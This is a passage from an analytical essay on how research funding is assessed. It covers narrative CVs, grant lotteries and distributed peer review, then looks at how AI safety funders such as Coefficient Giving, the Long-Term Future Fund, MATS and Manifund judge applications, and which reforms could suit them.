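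In a pilot at the University of Glasgow, early-career researchers reported spending two days converting a traditional CV into a narrative one, and reviewers took up to two days to read eight narrative CVs. At that rate, a committee member with 40 applicants would need up to two working weeks.

These are mostly opinions about the format, and they don't show whether it changes who gets funded. CoARA's *Narrative CV* notes that most experiments study these CVs as funders introduce them, without a controlled comparison. Researchers working with the FNR are now analysing 1,211 narrative CVs to see whether what people emphasise affects their chances, and whether this differs by gender, seniority or discipline. For *Writing and reviewing narrative CVs* (2026), Frith, Hutton and colleagues interviewed researchers from under-represented groups and examined whether a CV's language influences reviewers.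 Ioppolo, Hampton and Abel piloted a more direct test, a randomised trial that compares the UK template with a standard CV in real hiring for postdoctoral jobs at Cambridge.

Until such trials settle the question, we can't be confident whether narrative CVs help women or just people who write well. They give a woman who has spent years mentoring students a place to say so, but they could favour men if they reward self-promotion. SNSF's consultants found that applicants who included broader contributions were not at a disadvantage, though this doesn't show that the contributions helped them.

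#### When AI writes the prose

AI weakens the objection that narrative CVs favour applicants who get help writing them, but it strengthens another. In the FNR's 2023 survey, about 20% of applicants said they had received a lot of support, while 54% said they had received little or none. Any applicant can now get competent editing from a language model, which can also turn a list of achievements into a readable narrative in minutes. That should help applicants who write in a second language or have no research office to coach them.

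Reviewers can no longer learn much from how well someone writes about their work. Any applicant, even one with little to report, can produce four confident paragraphs about leadership and openness, so the useful part of a narrative CV is the part a reviewer can check. A panel learns almost nothing from "I am committed to sharing my data", but it can check "three laboratories used my dataset, and here are their papers".

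About 70% of reviewers in the FNR's survey had used ORCID or other online sources to verify claims, mostly about publications, education and jobs. Claims about mentoring and policy advice are harder to verify, although recognising such work was a main purpose of the format. If each of 40 applicants makes four claims and each claim takes ten minutes to check, a panel needs about 27 hours. Checking only a shortlist of ten applicants takes under seven. A funder that won't pay for even this may do better with a plain list of contributions and links, which is quicker to write and to read.

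### Drawing lots among close proposals

Funders use partial lotteries because reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. The funder rejects the weak proposals, may fund the clearly best ones outright, and draws lots among the rest.

The case for this depends on reviewers being better at rejecting weak applications than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. However, a similar gap would appear if reviewers each picked a quarter of applications at random. They would agree on 75% of the applications that one of them had turned down and 25% of those that one had picked. The review *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) provides better support. It reports that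 the best rejected proposals do as well on bibliometric indicators, on average, as the accepted ones.

#### How wide to make the band

Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reviewers' average scores have a reliability of 0.5. The table shows the expected quality of the 20 winners under different selection rules.

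| How the funder chooses | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|
| The 20 best, if it could identify them | 64.0 |
| The 20 highest scores | 59.9 |
| The 15 highest scores, then 5 by lot from the next 10 | 59.7 |
| The 8 highest scores, then 12 by lot from the next 30 | 58.5 |
| 20 by lot from the 60 that pass a quality threshold | 54.6 |
| 20 by lot from all 100 | 50.0 |

A lottery among ten proposals loses almost no information, because the scores are a poor guide to which of the ten is better. The top-scoring proposal in that band has only about a 60% chance of being better than the lowest-scoring one. In the band of 30, that chance is about 77%, so a lottery discards useful information from the scores. A funder can set the band by deciding how sure it wants to be before preferring one proposal to another, and drawing lots wherever it is less sure than that.

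SNSF does something similar. Panel members vote individually on a nine-point scale, and a statistical model turns their votes into a ranking that accounts for the uncertainty in each proposal's score. SNSF funds the highest-ranked proposals that its budget allows, and may draw lots among proposals of equivalent quality near the funding line. Panel members worried that their scores were bunching at the top of the scale and that too many proposals were entering the draw as a result. The consultants analysed 3,137 proposals and found these worries largely unfounded.

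Instead of drawing lots, a funder could get more reviews. In the example, nine reviews per proposal instead of three would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.75, and the average quality of the 20 top-scoring proposals from 59.9 to 62.1. But the funder would have to find 600 more reviews.

#### The British Academy's lottery

In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, chose a much wider band for its small research grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers decide only whether an application is good enough, and every application that passes enters the draw. The Academy wanted a simpler, more transparent process that took less of its assessors' time. For grants this small, those benefits may justify a considerable loss of precision, because careful ranking could cost a large share of the money being allocated.

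RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)* reports that more than 2,000 applications have gone into the draw, with more non-white applicants and a wider geographical spread. The Academy announced early signs of greater diversity among winners and their institutions in *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants have also accepted their results more readily.

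The Academy changed its rules for everyone at once, so comparing winners before and after can't separate the effect of the draw from the effect of a change in who applied. A fair draw guarantees that, on average, the winners resemble the applicants who passed the threshold, so it preserves any bias in how reviewers apply that threshold.

Lotteries also encourage a form of salami slicing, in which applicants divide one project into several applications. If each application that passes has a 40% chance of a grant, dividing a project into three raises the chance of at least one grant to 78%. A limit of one application per person helps, though colleagues can still submit the other two pieces. If a lottery attracts more applicants to the same number of grants, everyone's chance falls and more people write unsuccessful applications.

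Some people object to lotteries in principle, because they think a funder that draws lots is avoiding its job. A donor or a taxpayer may want a reason for each decision. The funder can reply that a reason isn't worth much if another panel would have given an equally good one for the opposite decision. A lottery also lets the funder learn what its grants achieve. Winners and losers in the draw differ only by chance, so comparing them some years later shows what the money changed. In the example with 12 winners and 18 losers, the funder would need many rounds to detect any effect that wasn't large.

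### Applicants review one another

Distributed peer review requires each applicant to score several other proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

Astronomers developed this method to allocate telescope time. In an early trial at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), 167 applicants each reviewed eight proposals. Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* reports that they agreed with one another about as often as members of ordinary committees did. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has used the method since 2021. ESO's *Comparison of Panel Review and Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) describes a study by John Carpenter and Andrea Corvillon of more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews, which found the outcomes statistically consistent with those of panels. This is good evidence that applicants' reviews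 are no noisier than panel members', but it doesn't show that either group picks the best science.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried distributed review in 2024 on "Open Up", a call for proposals in the humanities and social sciences. All 140 proposals went through both distributed review and the usual panel, and the foundation agreed to fund proposals that either route selected. The 323 applicants, many of whom had applied in teams, each reviewed four or five proposals. Distributed review took six weeks and the panel route took 13 to 14, according to Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025). Wonkhe's *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction* reports only some overlap between the two routes' choices, as one would expect from the NeurIPS experiments.

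Each proposal received about ten reviews, far more than most funders can arrange. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.77. This calculation assumes that applicants judge independently, honestly and as well as other reviewers do.

Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to be dishonest, since marking down a rival improves their own chances. One applicant can't do much harm in a large call, because most of the proposals they review will be far from the funding line. The Volkswagen Foundation also ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, which discards extreme scores and protects better against one hostile reviewer than against several. Suppose that eight of ten reviewers give a proposal 7 and two hostile ones give it 1. The ordinary average is 5.8, but dropping the highest and lowest scores raises it to 6.25. If only one reviewer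 were hostile and the other nine gave it 7, the trimmed mean would be 7.

Applicants who want to help one another can also do so more easily in a small, specialised call. If a funder assigns proposals at random among hundreds of applicants, two friends are unlikely to review each other's. In a call with 20 applicants from one specialism, they may well do so, and they will probably recognise each other's projects even without names. The funder can exclude known collaborators, but may then run out of reviewers who understand the work.

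A funder could reward applicants for giving scores close to everyone else's, which would discourage both sabotage and favouritism. But it would also encourage them to guess the popular opinion, and would penalise the one reviewer who saw the merit of an unusual idea. Applicants may also borrow ideas from the proposals they read, which is harder to detect than a suspicious score.

Applicants short of time can have a language model write their reviews, which might even be better than what they would have written in a hurry. But if half the applicants use the same model, ten reviews contain far fewer than ten independent opinions, and averaging won't remove errors the model repeats. The scores might still agree very well, so the funder couldn't discover the problem by measuring reliability.

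## How AI safety research is judged now

At most funders of AI safety research, a handful of people who know the field read an application and decide whether they believe in it, often before the applicant has published much. Few funders use a formula or a large panel. Counts of papers and citations, and even an h-index, appear mainly in the figures that research programmes publish about themselves. Applicants and funders disagree about whether personal judgement is good enough for the sums involved.

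### A few readers and a score

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published criteria for its AI governance grants. It considers whether the applicant has a convincing theory of change (the steps by which the work is supposed to reduce the danger), a track record, good strategic judgement and an awareness of what could go wrong. It also considers cost-effectiveness and whether the size of the grant suits the fund. It judges these criteria together and doesn't publish their weights. None of them is a count of outputs, although an assessor could count outputs when judging a track record.

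Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves, and that it would probably open further calls later. Until it does, published criteria are less useful to AI governance researchers, who first have to come to the staff's attention.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants, had one manager assess each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and score it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund paid if the average passed a threshold. In 2023 the fund raised the threshold to 2.9, from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years. If two managers gave an application 4 and 3, it would pass with an average of 3.5. If a third manager then gave it 1, the average would drop to 2.7 and the application would fail, though it would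 have passed under the earlier thresholds.

The Long-Term Future Fund had little time to assess applications. Its former chair's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that it received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. The share it funded rose from 16% to 30%. The fund has also published fictionalised examples of applications close to its threshold, and in one it describes an investigator who has published "in major journals". That phrase conflicts with DORA's principles, but it is one detail in a paragraph about the person's work, and the example includes no score based on impact factors.

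The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to estimate how much good each additional sum of money would do at each organisation, and software turns the estimates into suggested grants. The fund planned to have six recommenders and between $10 million and $20 million for the main track of its 2026 round. The table gives a smaller hypothetical case with two recommenders, two organisations and $300,000. It shows how much good each recommender thinks each successive $100,000 would do.

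| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 on organisation A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Recommender 1 on organisation B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Recommender 2 on organisation A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommender 2 on organisation B | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Average for A | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Average for B | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Each $100,000 goes to the organisation where it is worth most. Recommender 1 would give A $200,000 and B $100,000, while recommender 2 would give everything to B. The average of the two gives A $100,000 and B $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a "synthetic mean Recommender" that works from such an average. It also explains that the funder decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the amounts at the end. The next year, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, an organisation's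 total was the sum of the recommendations from three separate tracks and the synthetic mean.

This procedure makes disagreements visible and stops the most talkative recommender from deciding everything. But its inputs are still what the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls "estimates of the marginal utility" of each grant, so if both recommenders are wrong about A in the same way, the average will be wrong too.

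The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. *Closing the LTFF* describes a plan for its managers to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method. The rest will go to a new Transformative AI Fund with a different leader. The managers didn't pass on the old name because they thought the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". A new team could have kept the scale from −5 to +5, but would have had to decide for itself what deserved a 3. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the same managers will continue to make grants, uses the scale, and its *Our grantmaking process* describes a threshold likely to fall between 2.5 and 3.

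### An h-index for a fellowship

MATS, a large fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, reports its output much as a university would. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said that its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations and "an org h-index of 37". In an earlier call, it reported 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, included the number of papers and the h-index in an appeal to donors, but this doesn't show that any donor relied on them.

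MATS's h-index of 37 is good evidence that other researchers use some of its fellows' work, but much weaker evidence of how good a typical fellow's work is, because an organisation's h-index grows with its size and age. If MATS doubled its papers and citations with no change in quality, its h-index would rise to about 52. A programme with a tenth as many fellows could produce better papers and still have a much lower h-index.

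Fellows work with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, whose employers can also count the fellows' papers. Adding up the totals would therefore count some work several times, as it would in the REF, whose rules let five universities submit the same paper.

People count citations even for work that academics seldom cite. MATS's website has a citations field in its entries for fellows' research, including the entry for the AI Futures Model by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025), an interactive website that forecasts AI progress. People who use that forecast to make plans may never write a paper that cites it.

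MATS also surveyed former fellows in 2024 about what difference the programme had made. Of the respondents, 68% said they had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Asking what would have happened without the programme is more informative than counting publications, but "possibly" could mean a wide range of probabilities. The response rate was also only 46%, with 72 replies, which implies about 157 former fellows. The share of all former fellows who had published could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if none of the non-respondents had, to 85%, if all of them had.

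### Predicting who will publish

An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, dated 10 May 2026, examines applicants and fellows from five cohorts. Its author had access to application records and mentors' private ratings, which suggests someone inside MATS or close to it. Because the analysis is unsigned, its figures deserve less weight than those MATS has published as its own.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* measures success by later papers. In the sixth cohort, 26 of 42 fellows had published something, compared with 12 of 87 in the ninth. The study rightly does not treat this as a decline, since the sixth cohort had had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months. Among the scores reviewers gave applicants in the eighth and ninth cohorts, the score for publication record best predicted whether a fellow would publish. The study recommends keeping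 that score, partly because it also predicted mentors' ratings fairly consistently.

People who have published before tend to publish again, so the finding is unsurprising, as the author says. It could still mislead a donor, because if MATS selects people who were going to publish anyway, their papers will raise its totals whether or not the fellowship helped them. An applicant who knows about the score also has a reason to split one project into two papers before applying.

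Another part of the analysis, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, examines a commercial coding test. In three cohorts, applicants who passed the mentors' bar outscored those who didn't in 70% to 78% of random pairings. But among those who got in, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

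That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose one in ten applicants gets in, and coding scores correlate at 0.43 with the selectors' overall judgement, which is about enough to produce the pattern in admissions. Suppose also that this judgement correlates at 0.7 with how well applicants would perform, and that the selectors give the test exactly the weight it deserves. The test's correlation with performance would then be 0.30 among all applicants but only 0.07 among those admitted, and a cohort of about 70 fellows is too small to distinguish 0.07 from zero. So a test can help reject weak applicants and still appear worthless among those admitted, just as NIH reviewers seemed to agree on nothing when Pier and colleagues gave them only applications that had already won funding.

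All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The ratings may be crude, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. For its tenth cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications and used language models to grade most of the early stages. This makes the process cheaper but doesn't provide a better measure of research ability to check the grades against.

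### What a later grant is worth

Manifund, a funding platform, gives individual "regrantors" a budget to spend on AI safety as they see fit. In 2023 four of them gave a total of $143,000 to help start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its early funding like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. On this measure, one success is worth more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

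But the measure mostly reflects one other funder's decision. If the value of the stake rises in proportion to the money raised, a $16 million grant from Coefficient Giving would have made the same $143,000 worth about $760,000, even though the research Timaeus had done by then would have been the same. The multiple would also be high for almost any group that started early in a field where donations later grew quickly. The comparison with a start-up makes this hard to see because it includes no figure for the average early grant.

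In Manifund's favour, a funder about to spend $160 million has good reason to look closely, and its money is harder to fake than 50 citations. The early grant also came before Timaeus was an obvious choice. The multiple is therefore some evidence of how well regrantors spot organisations that will later impress large funders, but judging whether the research reduces any danger would require knowing what Coefficient Giving saw in it.

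Later funding would be a less reliable measure of a grant's quality if regrantors' budgets depended on it. Manifund offers larger budgets to regrantors who make good grants. If it judged grants by how much money the recipients later raised, regrantors would have an incentive to back skilled fundraisers or people whom Coefficient Giving's staff already liked. Funders would then be copying one another while appearing to confirm one another's judgement.

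Some of Manifund's other examples are better evidence because they describe what people did with the research. A $190,000 grant paid consultants to help build a dataset of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became the standard test in work on making models forget such knowledge. A $25,000 grant supported six months of work by Joseph Bloom, who released a software library that many interpretability researchers use. Like REF impact case studies, these examples let an outsider check that the research was used, but a list of "top hits" doesn't show how many grants led to nothing. Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so a patient reader could find out.

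### The argument over rubrics

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had closed for lack of money, accused the main safety funders of deciding by intuition. He had received polite rejections without scores, benchmarks or any explanation of how the funders compared his group with others. He asked them to publish scoring rubrics that list what they want, how many points each item is worth and what an applicant must do to earn those points. Under his proposal, a funder could still overrule the total score but would have to write down why.

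He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services on this model. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance, so applicants could roughly predict how they would do. At an AI safety fund, he argued, neither the applicant nor the funder can be sure that a decision follows from the funder's principles, because nobody has written them down in a usable form.

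He was a disappointed applicant and an advocate who wanted the funders to move money from research to advocacy, but that doesn't make him wrong about procedure. One fund manager told him that no functioning fund has formal criteria, which is false, since public funders and ordinary foundations routinely publish theirs. A better objection is that if funders scored advocacy groups by their meetings with congressional staff, the groups would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings.

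He replied that a funder can add a factor for the quality of meetings, and then further factors, until cheating becomes harder than doing the job. He pointed to food inspectors, whose checklists are public and make kitchens cleaner. But an inspector can see whether a floor is clean, while nobody can see from a new interpretability paper how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The extra factors for research would therefore themselves be either judgements or counts. He suggested some counts, including papers per dollar, which is almost exactly the basis on which Australia paid universities.

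Written criteria don't have to be countable. REF panels judge work against published definitions of originality, significance and rigour, and don't award stars for volume. Much of the dispute comes from confusing rubrics with metrics. There is a strong case for writing criteria down and sharing them with applicants, even where the case for counting is weak. Rubrics probably won't make grantmakers agree, since NIH reviewers use a common scale and still differ widely over the same proposal.

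One grantmaker suggested measuring every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would score 100 micro-dooms. He later decided such estimates were too hard to make and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. The former head of the Center for AI Policy thought even an estimate to the nearest power of ten would be an improvement.

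Rough estimates improve a fund's choices more when the gap between projects is larger. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If one project's estimate is three times another's, it has only about a 63% chance of being the better project. If its estimate is a hundred times higher, the chance is about 92%. A fund could use estimates this rough to avoid a very bad choice, but they wouldn't help it choose between two decent interpretability projects, and grantmakers spend much of their time on choices like that.

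### Who should check the results

A separate argument began in 2026, when an evaluation specialist examined 17 programmes that train AI safety researchers. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She proposed following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, using later publications as one outcome. This could be cheap, because the programmes already hold the application scores and papers are public.

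MATS's co-director agreed that an independent evaluator would be valuable and said he would fund one if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest. But he doubted that it would necessarily do better than Coefficient Giving, which had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. These programmes mainly aim to reduce extreme risks, but nobody can observe soon whether they have done so, and he thought the available proxies could be badly misleading. Specialists disagree about whether some well-known alignment techniques have made the world safer. An evaluator would need to understand such disputes, and funders already struggle to hire people who do.

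Both points about difficulty are fair, but they apply equally to Coefficient Giving's staff. If proxies mislead, they also mislead private evaluators, and outsiders can't spot mistakes in an evaluation they haven't seen. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of MATS, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists members of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team as mentors. These mentors will know the fellows' work far better than a visiting consultant would, but they will find it harder to conclude that the programme isn't worth the money.

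The proposed comparison has limits. Suppose that 60% of 40 fellows publish within two years, compared with 40% of 40 applicants who just missed a place. That would be a large effect, yet a study of this size would detect it less than half the time, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never near the cut-off and may account for most of a programme's value. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only that the fellowship causes people to publish, not whether their papers were useful. It would still be much better than asking former fellows to imagine their lives without MATS. The argument has already led ML4Good, another training programme, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application.

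### How much gaming is there?

Applicants to MATS have an incentive to game its selection process. The program accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and a place can lead to a job at a leading AI company. One critic argued that as admission gets harder, more applicants will learn to look like promising safety researchers when they aren't. MATS's side replied that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved over time.

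Coding scores are weak evidence for that reply, because they would rise if applicants practised more and they don't predict mentors' ratings among those admitted. The unsigned analysis also found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. A steady average is hard to interpret, because mentors may expect more as fellows improve. It doesn't support the critic either, who would presumably expect ratings to fall.

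The clearest evidence of cheating is in a technical note in the analysis of the coding test, whose author converted entries marked "cheated" to a score of zero. At least some applicants therefore appear to have cheated, though the note doesn't include a count. The analysis also found signs that reviewers marked down applications that looked AI-written. Using a language model to write an application may be gaming or ordinary editing, and the author wanted MATS to tell applicants which uses it allows.

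The evidence on research outputs is thinner still. Evdaimon and colleagues found that researchers who orchestrate citations tend to have few citations for their h-index. MATS has 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, and dividing the citations by the square of the h-index gives 5.4, compared with a median of 4.1 for individual scientists. Comparing an organisation with individuals is loose, but the result gives no reason for suspicion, and nothing in these figures resembles the Italian self-citations or the Brazilian journals.

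Safety funders may have avoided such problems because they rely so little on counts. Campbell's law applies to indicators that people use to make decisions, and hardly anyone in this field gets a grant by formula. Applicants can instead try to influence the opinions of a few grantmakers by adopting their vocabulary, citing their favourite arguments and seeking them out at events. Citation data would not show this, and applicants might do it sincerely.

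### Tractable problems and important ones

A more serious charge, made by some people in the field, is that even honest AI safety researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress and neglect those that would matter most if AI systems became far more capable than people. These critics compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Short deadlines and conference reviewing can push researchers toward problems that are likely to yield quick results. A MATS fellow has 12 weeks to produce something, with a possible extension, and a machine learning conference is more likely to accept an improvement on a known benchmark than an unfinished theory of what it means for a machine to have goals. Suppose a researcher can choose between a problem with a 60% chance of a result worth 1 and another with a 5% chance of a result worth 20. The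 second is worth more on average, 1.0 against 0.6, but 19 times out of 20 it would leave her with nothing to show at grant renewal. A funder that supported 20 people on problems of the second kind would have a 64% chance of at least one success, provided it didn't end their funding individually when their projects failed.

The example depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of success on the hard problem is 2% instead of 5%, its average value drops to 0.4 and the researcher is right to choose the other one. Defenders of tractable work can argue that the supposedly important problems may be insoluble, or may be solved too late for the systems the solutions were meant for. Researchers who experiment on existing models can at least find out when they are wrong. Tractable projects also sometimes turn into important ones. Neuronpedia, which Manifund supported with $2,500 when it was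 an idea for a game, became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

The limited data on whether incentives are pushing researchers towards work with visible results doesn't settle much. MATS's leaders say they mostly train "iterators", who are good at running and refining experiments. They think the share of fellows inclined to develop new theoretical ideas has fallen, while the absolute number has probably grown with the programme. That describes a change in the mix of people, not a loss to the field. In a proper test, people who disagree about AI risk would rate researchers' problems for importance and difficulty before the work began, and someone would then track which problems attracted effort and money. Until that is done, the charge rests on an argument about incentives. The argument is plausible, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same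 drift, but nobody has measured how far the drift has gone or what harm it has done.

### A journal for work that conferences pass over

In early 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment journal, partly to give theoretical work a venue. They want papers that need closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but that a machine learning conference would probably reject, such as work on the theory of agents, safety proofs or the foundations of interpretability. Reviewers are to judge whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding of the subject. The founders decided against judging papers by their likely effect on the world because they don't trust anyone's ability to predict it.

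The journal plans to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Conferences rely on unpaid volunteers, and a volunteer with six papers to review has little reason to check a proof. Pay and credit should encourage reviewers to read more carefully, but the field is small, and named reviewers may hesitate to criticise someone who could soon be reviewing their own papers or grant applications.

Reviewers will write an abstract for each accepted paper, explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and what its limitations are. When NeurIPS accepts a paper, by contrast, a grantmaker learns only that one committee approved it, and another might well have rejected it. A reviewer who has read the proof can explain in the abstract that the main theorem holds but depends on an assumption no real system meets. Authors also lose some control over how readers see their work, since most people who look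 at a paper read little beyond its abstract.

The founders intend to use language models for tasks such as flagging checkable errors and finding suitable reviewers. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They have also promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. These would measure how smoothly the journal runs, but authors can be satisfied with reviews that are too lenient. A better test would be to send some papers to two sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did, and compare the abstracts they write.

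When it was announced, the journal had two managing editors, funding for its first year and an advisory board that included Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The organisers were still recruiting editors and reviewers, and expected to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. The journal's initial scope excludes replications of experiments and, for now, speculative philosophy. One commenter objected that most of the central questions in alignment are philosophical. The organisers replied that they could only review a subject for which they had a good editor, and that a new journal would suffer if it seemed soft.

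## Which remedies safety funders could adopt

Universities developed their remedies for a large, slow system of research assessment. REF panels can draw on academics from the whole country and have seven or eight years between exercises. AI safety funders have fewer reviewers and much less time, so they would have to adapt most of these remedies, and some may not suit them at all.

### How safety funding differs

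A physicist who loses a grant usually keeps a university salary and can apply to other funders, but a safety group may depend on one funder. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) says that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, aimed to provide about half the budget of MIRI, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI risk. When one funder matters that much, researchers will try to meet its criteria whether or not it writes them down, and a mistaken criterion can misdirect much of the field.

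The people best able to judge a safety project have often worked with its authors, mentored them or competed with them for the same money. Many work at AI companies, which have a stake in what research looks promising. Some can't accept a fee for reviewing. The new Alignment Journal, which plans to pay its reviewers, expects this to be true of most government scientists and some foreign students.

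Safety researchers publish in journals, at machine learning conferences and workshops, on preprint servers and on forums, and some release only a software tool. A funder that counted only conference papers would miss much of this. Other work is never published. A method for defeating a model's safeguards may be too dangerous to release, and a company may keep its safety team's results private, in which case a funder may pay for work the company has already done.

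Many grantmakers also expect AI to become far more capable within a few years, and want to make decisions within weeks. Delaying every decision by three months would be a serious drawback, even for a remedy that cost no money. Reviewing finished grants avoids this delay because no applicant is waiting for the result.

### Reading a few outputs

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four existed as papers, and two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of these. Eight outside academics, mostly computer science professors, also wrote reviews. A staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and staff and advisers then met for a day. Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against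 a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The next year a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of that review. Open Philanthropy was also less worried by then that a big grant would look like a strong endorsement, although its advisers were still sceptical on balance.

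Open Philanthropy learned far more by reading results than it could have by counting five of them, but its conclusion depended heavily on which ones it read and who read them. MIRI's director, Soares (2016), raised a related problem in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Soares agreed with a reviewer that one of the papers was not very impressive, and said the same of another, but argued that the two were interesting because of how they fitted together. Each handled one part of a problem, and the simple methods for the two parts were incompatible. Someone who reads only one of the papers can't see how they fit together. A funder could let grantees add a page explaining how their outputs relate, though this is an inference from MIRI's case and nobody has shown that it improves reviews.

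MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected this whether or not it had made real progress, so the prediction coming true didn't help to show whether it had.

As in the REF, limiting how many outputs can be submitted makes it pointless to split a good study into weaker papers, but it still rewards producing a lot. Suppose two groups produce work of the same average quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points. One produces three outputs and submits them all. The other produces 30 and submits its best three, which will average about 17 points more. A funder that cares only about a group's best work may accept this, but AI makes it much easier to produce 30 outputs and choose among them. The funder could instead ask for a full list of outputs, then read two chosen by the grantee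 and one drawn at random. The grantee could leave failures off the list, so the funder should compare the list with the original proposal.

### Written criteria and named users

DORA advises funders to publish their selection criteria and to define what would count as success before a programme starts. Published criteria help applicants who don't know the grantmakers personally, and defining success in advance stops a funder from changing the goal afterwards to match the results. Writing the criteria might take staff a few days. Applicants will copy the wording, so a reviewer has to ask for evidence that the work meets each criterion.

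The Alignment Journal has a good example of a criterion that can't be reduced to a count. It looks for papers whose main claim would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and it accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong". But funders shouldn't copy the whole policy, because the journal plans to decline most benchmark and dataset papers without review, and one of Manifund's most useful grants helped to build a dataset. Authors could also get round the rule by attaching a theorem to an ordinary evaluation.

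Case studies would help funders give credit for tools and posts that few people cite. Following the REF's example, a funder could ask each grantee for one page that names a team that used the work, what the team changed and what it would otherwise have done. The REF audits only some of its case studies, but a funder with 60 grants could phone one user per grant in about 30 hours. A friendly engineer may still exaggerate, so it would help to ask to speak to someone who tried the work and stopped using it. Some companies won't agree to be named publicly, though they may talk to the funder privately. Even an accurate case study shows only that somebody used the research, which may not have made AI any safer.

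### Several indicators, and a right of reply

Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by inflating one of them. Manheim also points out that whatever a measure omits gets a weight of zero. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art counts for nothing, and even a crude measure of art would reduce the pressure to drop it. A safety funder could consider citations, downloads and the number of outside teams using a tool, and include a sentence on the limits of each measure. For example, download counts include daily downloads of the same package by automated systems. A grantee may still be able to inflate several measures at once, as with Italy's thresholds.

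Manheim suggests using some measures as thresholds, so that people have less reason to push them as high as possible. A funder might check whether at least two outside teams use a tool, and give no credit for more. That would remove the reward for adding teams beyond the second, but a grantee with only one would have a strong reason to persuade a friend's team to use the tool.

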